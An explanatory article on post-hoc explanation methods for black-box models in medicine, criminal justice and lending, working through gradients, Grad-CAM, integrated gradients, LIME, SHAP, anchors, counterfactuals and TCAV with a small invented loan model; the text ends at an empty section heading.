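# Post-hoc explanations of black-box models in healthcare, criminal justice and finance

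## What is a black-box model, and who wants it explained?

A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Hospitals, courts and lenders use such models to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease, a defendant to be arrested again or a borrower to default. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output. A separate procedure produces it afterwards, without changing the model. Research on making models understandable is called explainable AI, or XAI.

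A prediction model is a function that takes numbers describing a case (a patient's vital signs, an applicant's debts, the brightness of every pixel in an X-ray) and returns a prediction, often a probability. In machine learning, a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs roughly match the known answers in a large set of past cases. In a linear model, each input has one parameter that a person can interpret directly, such as the amount each missed payment adds to the predicted risk. A deep network passes the input through many layers of simple arithmetic, each working on the results of the one before, so a single parameter seldom means anything a person could name. The chest X-ray network that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues describe in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) had 6,963,081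 parameters.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that complexity and secrecy leave outsiders in different positions. People know which inputs a complicated but public model uses and can try to analyse its parts, whereas they may not even be able to run a case through a simple but secret one. Secrecy also gives owners a reason to add complexity, since competitors could work out a very simple formula from its outputs.

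Many of the standard examples in this field are not deep networks. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is not a machine-learning model. According to Rudin, experts designed it, and people could probably follow it if its owner published it. Much credit scoring uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, or tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. A person can read one tree as a series of yes-or-no questions but cannot follow hundreds together, and Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, count large tree ensembles as black boxes alongside deep networks. Medical imaging is the area where deep networks dominate, so a finding about explanations of image networks may not apply to a loan decision.

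### Why a good test score was not enough

Developers normally judge a model on cases they held back from training. The study by Zech and colleagues is probably the best-known example of why people may need to know how a model works even when it does well on those cases.

Researchers gathered chest X-rays, 158,323 in all, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on pooled images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The model scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

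Much of the higher AUC came from telling the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH, so predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital identified it correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from these two. When the researchers tested the pneumonia model within one hospital at a time, where recognising the hospital couldn't help, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

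Zech and colleagues then checked the mechanism by building training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. With equal rates at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on images from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. In other words, the ordinary test score rose while performance on patients from elsewhere got worse. (The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the outside figures are imprecise, but the gap in the lopsided case is much too large for that to explain.)

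Most people remember the word PORTABLE from this case. It is often printed in a corner of images taken with a portable scanner, which technicians bring to patients too ill to leave their beds. The paper suggests only that a network "could potentially learn" to rate portable scans as likelier to show pneumonia. More direct evidence comes from a blog post by Zech, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, which includes heatmaps of the regions that pushed a prediction up or down. One image ranked at the 88th percentile for pneumonia risk even though the patch of lung that suggested pneumonia counted heavily against the diagnosis. The regions that raised the prediction were the edges of the image, the word PORTABLE and the marker that technicians place to show left and right. Zech could not measure how much this mattered overall, because the NIH data do not record which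 scans were portable. Rudin, like many who retell the case, omits that caveat.

In later work on COVID-19, researchers swapped the text between an X-ray from an infected patient and one from an uninfected patient. They found that their networks' performance depended on the text markers, as Physics World reported in *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Changing the marker and watching the output gives better evidence than a heatmap, which only suggests that the marker matters.

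Testing at another hospital catches some of these shortcuts but may miss this one. Doctors everywhere order portable scans for their sickest patients, so a model that relied on the marker might also do well at a new hospital, yet be of little use to a doctor who ordered the X-ray to find out what is in the lungs. The wider problem persists. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes imaging models with reported accuracy above 99% that were often unusable in clinics, possibly because images of the same patient had ended up in both the training and the validation data.

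### Kinds of explanation

Zech's heatmaps are saliency maps, which score each region of an image by its share in the prediction. They are post-hoc because they were drawn after the network was finished. The alternative is an interpretable model, whose form is restricted so that people can follow how it reaches its output. Rudin gives the example of a lending model made of short rules, such as refusing anyone with at least four bad past trades (credit accounts that went wrong). The rule is the actual reason for the refusal, so nobody needs a second procedure to reconstruct it.

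Liao and Varshney observe that organisations choose opaque models because these often predict better on the data at hand, need less human effort to prepare the inputs and come ready-made. How often they predict better is disputed.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global one covers the model's behaviour in general. A local method might identify the inputs that most affected the prediction for a particular patient, the training cases that most influenced it, or the smallest change to the input that would have altered it. A common global method is to train a simple model, such as a single decision tree, to copy the black box's outputs, and then examine that model. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations, none of whom reported a global method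 in use.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, while plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use an invented case to show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a system highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever its answer is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Better decisions and user approval are therefore not evidence of faithfulness.

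The X-ray heatmaps illustrate the opposite combination, an implausible explanation that may be faithful. A radiologist would find the explanation implausible because a printed label is a terrible reason to diagnose pneumonia. If the explanation was faithful, it was valuable because it exposed a fault in the model. An explanation altered to look medically sensible would have hidden the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about plausible but unfaithful explanations in court, where a judge may mistake one for the model's real reasoning. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats this as an open problem, since a model's decision process is not directly observable and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions.

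### The field's origin in 2016

People had worked on understandable models for decades, but two events in 2016 made explanation a named research field and a legal compliance issue.

The first was the Explainable AI programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military. The agency formulated the programme in 2015, began the research in 2017 and ended it in 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. In August 2016 the programme's David Gunning presented it to prospective bidders in slides titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The explanations were intended for end users who depend on a system's recommendations and need to know why it made them, when it fails and when to trust it. Bidders could modify deep learning so that it produced explainable features, build interpretable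 models, or infer an explainable model from any existing one treated as a black box. Gunning's programme update of November 2017, which had the same title, listed medicine, finance and law among the areas of need. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) credit the programme with making post-hoc methods mainstream, but complain that interpretable models became an afterthought.

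In the same year, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Articles 13 to 15 give people subject to automated decisions access to "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Bhatt and colleagues quote it. Rudin notes that it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful. Still, companies now had a legal reason to buy or build explanation tools. The regulation protects people affected by a model's decisions, whose needs differ from those of the users DARPA had in mind.

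### What each party wants to know

Clinicians want explanations that help them weigh a model's advice. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten doctors in intensive and emergency care at a children's hospital in Toronto. The intensive-care doctors imagined an alarm warning of an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. The doctors wanted to know which variables had led to such a prediction, so that they could compare them with their own judgement and justify their next steps to colleagues and patients. They also wanted to know when the model was likely to be unreliable, for instance because it lacked part of a patient's history. They would accept an imperfect model if the reasons for its errors were clear. Examples of similar past patients, a popular form of explanation among researchers, did not appeal to them under time pressure. The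 interviews covered a small group at one hospital, already familiar with such tools and speaking about hypothetical ones, and did not test whether the explanations they asked for would improve their decisions.

A clinician needs to rely on a model appropriately, which is different from trusting it or relying on it more. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the model will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is behaviour, meaning how far a person's decision follows the model. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers often measure one and report the other. It cites a 2003 experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) ties appropriate reliance to a person's ability to tell correct advice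 from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A doctor who accepts every suggestion from a model that is right nine times in ten will usually be right, but only because the model is, and will also follow it when it is wrong.

A judge faces a similar task with a risk score, and needs to know which factors it leaves out, so as not to overlook those or count the others twice. A defendant wants to find out whether the score rests on a wrong entry or an unfair factor, and to challenge it if so.

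A refused borrower may also want to contest the decision, but the more practical question is often what to change before applying again. A counterfactual explanation addresses this by describing a small difference in the input that would have changed the decision, such as $1,000 less debt.

Regulators and auditors care about how a model behaves across many people. The financial firms that Bhatt and colleagues studied had to audit every model internally before using it, and wanted explanations to help check whether the model was sound. One test was to alter the inputs slightly and look for unexpectedly large swings in the output.

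Developers want to find faults in a model. They want to know why it does badly on certain cases, or whether five inputs would do as well as sixty. Bhatt and colleagues found that, in practice, engineers and data scientists used most of the explanations, to check models before release, and that the people affected by the decisions seldom saw any. One reason was that explanations often conflicted with expert opinion, which helped developers find errors but made the explanations awkward to show to customers.

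An explanation of a refused loan that helps one party may not help another. If it lists the weight of each input, with a short credit history at the top, a developer can check the list for inputs that should not be there. The borrower cannot lengthen a credit history by next month, so advice about debt would be more useful to them. That advice would not help a regulator who wants to know whether the model treats two groups of applicants differently, because it concerns one person and one possible change.

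The aims can also conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) contrasts the formality and accountability regulators and auditors require with the simplicity users want and the trust managers hope to build. A hospital manager who has bought a diagnostic model may prefer explanations that reassure the staff, while a doctor deciding about one patient needs an explanation that will sometimes give reason to overrule the model.

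## How do attribution and counterfactual methods explain one prediction?

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share of a prediction, as a saliency map does for an image. Attributions and counterfactual explanations both compare the actual prediction with the model's output for other inputs, and much of the difference between methods comes from which other inputs they use. An invented lending model, small enough to check by hand, illustrates this.

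The model takes three yes/no features, each coded as 1 or 0: high income ($A$), low debt ($D$) and a clean repayment history ($H$). Its score is

$$f(A, D, H) = 10 + 20A + 30DH$$

and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 40. High income is worth 20 points on its own. Low debt and a clean history are worth 30 points together but nothing separately. An applicant who has none of the three scores 10, and the lender refuses. A reference applicant who has all three scores 60.

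### Gradients and saliency maps

The simplest way to explain the score of 10 is to change one feature at a time and run the model again. Giving the applicant a high income adds 20 points. Low debt alone adds nothing, and neither does a clean history alone, because each raises the score only when combined with the other. The attributions are 20 for income, 0 for debt and 0 for history. Anyone who can submit made-up cases to the model can calculate them.

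An image network may have more than a hundred thousand inputs, so changing them one by one is slow. The gradient gives a similar answer much faster. It lists a slope for each input, which is how fast the output rises when that input increases slightly and the others stay fixed. If the loan formula also accepted fractions, its gradient would be $(20, 30H, 30D)$, which is again (20, 0, 0) for the applicant. For the reference applicant it is (20, 30, 30). These slopes add up to 80, although the two applicants' scores differ by only 50 points, because losing either the low debt or the clean history removes the same 30 points.

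Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to draw saliency maps. Near a given image $I_0$, they approximated the network's score for a class $c$ (such as "dog") by a linear function:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each number in $w$ is the slope for one colour channel of one pixel. The map shows the largest slope at each pixel, ignoring sign, so it does not separate evidence for the class from evidence against it. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust a network's parameters in training, computes the slopes in one run when applied to the pixels. This requires access to the network's parameters.

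A saliency map of this kind shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly. A doctor more likely wants to know which pixels produced the score, and these can be different pixels. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ does, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns no importance to the only input. Similarly, if a network's pneumonia score is already near its maximum, a slightly denser shadow on the lung might barely change it.

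### Grad-CAM

Another weakness of pixel-level maps is that they can look nearly identical for different classes, as Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) observed in *Grad-CAM* for a photograph of a cat and a dog. Their method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping, uses gradients at a late stage of the network instead of at the pixels.

It works on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, layer after layer. Each layer produces a set of grids called feature maps, and each map records where one learned pattern occurs and how strongly. By the last convolutional layer, the patterns are fairly complex, such as parts of objects, but the maps still show roughly where they are in the image.

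To explain the score $y^c$ for class $c$, Grad-CAM first computes the slope of the score with respect to every cell of each feature map $A^k$, and averages the slopes over the map's $Z$ cells:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is large when a stronger presence of pattern $k$ would raise the score. The method then adds up the maps using these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

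$$L^c = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Software stretches the result over the image as a heatmap that shows where the network detected patterns supporting the chosen class. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 cells by 14, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A map this coarse can locate a region of the lung but not the edge of a small lesion. Setting negative totals to zero also removes evidence against the class. In Zech's X-ray, a standard Grad-CAM map for pneumonia would have left out the patch of lung that counted against the diagnosis.

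Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internal activity and gradients, but it doesn't require retraining or redesigning the network. It can't be used on the loan model, which has no grid of positions to map.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with flat slopes by collecting gradients along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and runs in a straight line to the actual input $x$:

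$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For an image, the method fades the picture in from black, averages the slope for pixel $i$ over all the stages, and multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel. Between 20 and 300 stages are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the exact integral. Like plain gradients, the method works only if the model has usable slopes and the user can access them.

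The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. With the reference applicant as the baseline, all three loan features fall together from 1 to 0. The slope for income is 20 throughout, so income gets −20. The slope for debt is $30H$, which falls steadily from 30 to 0 and averages 15, so debt gets −15. History gets −15 for the same reason, and the three attributions add up to the full difference of −50.

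Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The attributions clustered on what seemed to be lesions and were negative inside them and positive around the rim, which suggested that the network responded to the lesions' boundaries.

The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero. In an X-ray, where air looks dark, this could hide a real finding. The result also depends on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms (properties that any good attribution should have) that the straight line was the natural choice, because it is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn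 (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

Yes/no features are a further problem because the path passes through applicants who cannot exist, such as one with half a clean history. If the lender replaced $30DH$ with $30D^2H$, every real applicant would get the same score, since squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. Yet integrated gradients would now attribute 20 points to debt and 10 to history.

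### LIME

All these methods need gradients, so they don't work on many of the models lenders use. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps at its cut-offs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If a model is secret, outsiders have no access to its gradients.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one case. The software first describes the case by features a person can understand, such as the presence of each word in a text or of each patch of similar pixels in an image. It then creates thousands of altered versions by removing words or greying out patches at random, and records the black box's output for each. Finally, it fits a linear model $g$ to those outputs, giving more weight to versions close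 to the original. Formally, it looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{dist}(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is an altered case, $z'$ is its description in understandable features, $\pi_x$ weights it by closeness to the original case, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of features. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. They show which features matter if one treats the model as linear around the original case.

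The user has to choose the width $\sigma$, which sets how far "around this case" extends. The loan model has only eight possible combinations of answers, so the fit can use all of them. If a combination's weight halves with each answer that differs from the applicant's, the best linear fit is about $6.7 + 20A + 10D + 10H$. Weighting all eight equally raises the coefficients for debt and history to 15, and narrowing the neighbourhood moves them towards zero. The first fit also gives the applicant a score of about 6.7, while the model's output is 10.

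With more features, LIME has to sample combinations at random, so its explanation of the same case can change between runs. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) lists several variants meant to stabilise it and presents a new one. The new variant chooses the altered cases expected to most reduce uncertainty about the coefficients, and reports the uncertainty that remains.

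The choice of understandable features limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", a prediction that the presence or absence of image patches can't explain. When the features suit the problem, LIME can reveal flaws in a model. One of their text classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion.

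### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced LIME's adjustable weights with a rule from game theory. The Shapley value divides what a group earns among its members according to what each adds to every possible subgroup. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) treats the features as the members and the prediction as the earnings. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $M$ features, the share of feature $i$ is

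$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features. The fraction looks complicated, but it only averages over every order in which the features could become known. Start with the reference applicant's 60 points and switch the answers to the refused applicant's one at a time. Three features allow six orders. Switching income costs 20 points in all of them. Switching debt costs 30 if the history is still clean and nothing if it is not, and debt comes before history in three of the six orders, so its average cost is 15. The same goes for history. The Shapley values are thus 20 for income, 15 for debt and 15 for history, all counted as points lost.

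The Shapley values match the integrated gradients for the original formula, but the two methods can disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attribute the whole change in output to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

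Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The shares add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values with different weights. The cases with no features or all features known get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the model exactly in those two cases. The weight of every other case depends only on how many features are known. For the loan, the six combinations with some but not all features known each get a weight of one third.

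The proof holds only once someone has settled what $v(S)$ means. Few models accept a case with blanks, so the software must fill in the unknown features somehow. The loan calculation used the reference applicant's answers. A lender could also use data on past applicants. Suppose half of them had all three good features and half had none, for an average score of 35. The refused applicant's Shapley values would then depend on the method of filling in:

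| How the unknown answers are filled in | Starting score | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the reference applicant | 60 | −20 | −15 | −15 |
| From past applicants, whatever their other answers | 35 | −10 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| From past applicants who match the answers already known | 35 | −8.3 | −8.3 | −8.3 |
| With the average of each answer | 27.5 | −10 | −3.75 | −3.75 |

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by matching applicants (the third row) and present the second and fourth rows as approximations. The second, known as interventional SHAP, is widely used, but it tests the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as low debt with a poor history. Matching avoids these combinations, but it can give credit to an answer the model ignores if that answer is correlated with ones the model uses. For example, if the application form had a fourth question that the model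 ignored, and everyone's answer to it matched their other three, that question would receive a quarter of the total. Interventional SHAP is probably better for describing what the model computes, and matching for describing what each answer indicates about the likely score.

The basic form of SHAP needs the model's outputs and a set of background cases. The number of subsets of features doubles with each extra feature, so the software generally has to sample them. A linear model with independent features doesn't need sampling, because each feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. TreeSHAP, a later version, uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly for tree ensembles.

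### Anchors

An attribution does not show which other cases it applies to. In a film review, for example, the word "not" counts towards a positive rating if the next word is "bad" and against it if the next word is "good". A reader who has seen only one of these explanations may wrongly assume that "not" has the same effect in other reviews. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore proposes explaining a prediction with an if-then rule whose conditions are nearly always enough to produce it, whatever the other features are.

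A rule $R$ has a precision, the share of altered cases satisfying it that get the same prediction as the original case $x$:

$$\text{precision}(R) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } R\big)$$

A rule's coverage is the share of all altered cases to which it applies. An anchor is a rule whose precision exceeds a threshold, typically 95%, and the best anchor is the one with the greatest coverage. The basic search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it samples altered cases to find the condition that raises precision most, and it stops when the rule very probably exceeds the threshold. The method needs only the model's outputs and a way to generate sensible altered cases.

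For the loan, "debt is not low" is a perfect anchor for refusal, since nobody without low debt reaches 40. "History is not clean" is also a perfect anchor. "Income is not high" fails because its precision is 75% if all combinations are equally common. If more people have high debt than a flawed history, the debt rule has greater coverage and becomes the explanation. High debt was enough for the refusal, but an applicant could easily misread the rule as meaning that paying off the debt would be enough for approval.

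Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model of 400 boosted trees trained on data from the Lending Club website. An anchor for one bad-loan prediction was a FICO score (a common US credit score) of 649 or less. For an applicant whose score was in the middle of the range, the rule also included the size of the loan. The Alan Turing Institute points out that the method must divide continuous features such as income into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that it may find no suitable rule if the model is very complex.

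### Counterfactuals as a nearest-point problem

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software has to find the closest case that would have received the decision the applicant wanted. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for this altered case, $x'$, by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

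The first term penalises missing the target score $y'$, and the second penalises distance from the real case. The software finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature $k$ typically varies, so a given change in income counts for less where incomes differ widely. Summing absolute differences favours solutions that change few features, and these solutions are easier to explain.

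For yes/no features, the median absolute deviation is usually zero, so counting the changes makes more sense. No single change gets the loan applicant to 40. High income plus either other feature gives only 30. Low debt plus a clean history gives exactly 40, so the nearest approved applicant has both but still has a low income.

Changing one feature at a time thus identifies only income, Shapley values rank income first, ahead of debt and history, and the counterfactual leaves income out. All three answers are correct, and they differ partly because the first two explain the score while the counterfactual explains the decision. Income is worth 20 points but never changes the outcome, because the model approves all and only applicants with low debt and a clean history, whatever their income. Shapley values for the decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, would give income zero and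 the other two features a half each. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard practice is to compute SHAP from the score and counterfactuals from the decision. A lender that gave the feature with the largest SHAP value as the main reason for a refusal would name income, although a pay rise alone would not get the applicant approved.

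The nearest counterfactual may require a change the person cannot make, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several, found by starting the search from different random points. A single counterfactual can show that a model depends on a protected characteristic but cannot rule this out. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. Some counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which showed that race had affected those predictions. None of the counterfactuals for white students changed their race, but this does not prove that race had no effect on their predictions.

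Wachter and colleagues used gradients for their search, but other search procedures need only the model's outputs. Neither approach is guaranteed to find the nearest point. With images, a change too slight for people to see may alter a network's prediction. Such changes, called adversarial perturbations, solve the same nearest-point problem but are useless as explanations, probably because the altered image no longer resembles any real one.

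### What imaging researchers and lenders use

Grad-CAM is the most common explanation method in medical imaging research. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* found Grad-CAM or a close relative in 21 of 32 studies, integrated gradients or ordinary saliency maps in four, and SHAP in two. Grad-CAM also accounts for 36 of the 76 uses of explanation methods counted in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*. A chest X-ray study from October 2025, *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection*, calls it the de facto standard for medical images. The split between methods is more even in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, where 53.4% of 305 studies with post-hoc explanations used heatmaps and similar visual methods, and 36.4% used methods such as SHAP and LIME.

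Researchers use Grad-CAM in radiology largely because it is convenient. It works on existing convolutional networks and takes a fraction of a second, whereas LIME needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network in 2016. Radiologists can also compare a heatmap directly with the anatomy, while a SHAP value for a single pixel would mean little to them.

These figures describe published studies, not hospital practice, and many studies use no explanation method. Only 47 of the 127 studies in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* used one, as did only 40 of the 213 in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*.

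In finance, SHAP and simpler rankings of features are the most common explanation methods. The Bank of England's 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, covered 118 firms, including insurers and investment firms as well as lenders. Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some explanation method. Feature importance, a general ranking of the inputs, was the most popular at 72%, followed by Shapley values at 64%.

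SHAP suits the models and data that lenders have. Gradient boosting, which usually means an ensemble of decision trees, made up 32% of all the AI uses in the survey. The name refers to how the ensemble is trained, and the finished trees have no useful gradient with respect to their inputs. A lender's inputs are also columns with plain meanings, such as income or missed payments, so the number SHAP gives each one is easy to understand. The numbers add up to the score, which makes them easy to check and rank. The ranking looks much like the list of principal reasons that US lenders must give a refused applicant, though it may not meet that requirement.

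## How do concept-based methods explain a medical network in doctors' terms?

A saliency map may be bright over the base of a lung because the network detected fluid there, or because it detected the tube a doctor inserted to drain the fluid. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) repeats a common complaint that saliency maps show which part of an image a network used but not what it detected there. A concept-based explanation is given in terms of ideas that people use, such as a type of lesion, instead of pixels.

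The best-known method is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). A TCAV score covers a whole class of images instead of the single image that a saliency map covers, and the user chooses the concepts to test.

### From examples to a score

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina, raise a network's score for mild diabetic eye disease. The doctor collects a set of photographs that show microaneurysms and a set of random photographs. Neither set has to come from the network's training data. In one of Kim's tests on everyday objects, 30 examples of a concept were enough. Software runs both sets through the network and records their activations, the numbers that each photograph produces in one chosen layer. It then trains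 a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector points at right angles to this boundary, towards the concept examples.

In an invented layer with only two units (a real one may have thousands), each photograph's activations are a pair of numbers. The microaneurysm photographs average (5, 6), the random ones average (2, 2), and both groups spread equally in all directions. The best boundary between the groups is then at right angles to the line joining their averages. The concept's direction runs along that line toward the microaneurysm average, so it is (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4), or $v_C = (0.6, 0.8)$ after scaling to length 1.

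The next step measures how the network's score for a class $k$ responds to a small move in that direction:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v_C$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the activations of photograph $x$, and $h_k$ for the rest of the network, which turns activations into the class score. The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists the slope of that score for each unit. Multiplying it by the concept's direction gives a directional derivative, which is positive if more of the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the photographs in the class, $X_k$, for which this happens:

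$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}$$

For five invented photographs of mild disease, the calculation might go as follows:

| Photograph | Slopes for the two units | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |
| 5 | (3, −2) | 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2 |

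Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Photographs 1 and 2 count equally, although the effect is ten times as large in the first, so the score does not mean that microaneurysms account for 80% of the prediction.

A classifier will find some direction between any two sets of photographs, even two random ones. A meaningless direction is as likely to point one way as the other, so its score should average about 0.5. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. If five runs gave 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8, the average would be 0.8 and the concept would pass ($t \approx 4.7$, $p \approx 0.01$). With scores of 1.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.0 and 0.8, the average would be 0.52 and the concept would fail.

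The test has two weaknesses. With 500 runs, even an average of 0.53 could pass, so a statistically significant concept may have little influence. Also, only the random photographs change between runs, so if all the microaneurysm photographs came from one clinic, the direction might partly represent that clinic's camera and still pass.

Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with written captions, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions and measured accuracy again to see how much each network relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. The researchers also showed 50 online workers pixel-level heatmaps, including integrated gradients, from two of the networks and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more.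 The workers were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is good evidence against those heatmaps, but it doesn't show that people understand TCAV better, because the workers never saw a TCAV score.

### What the medical studies found

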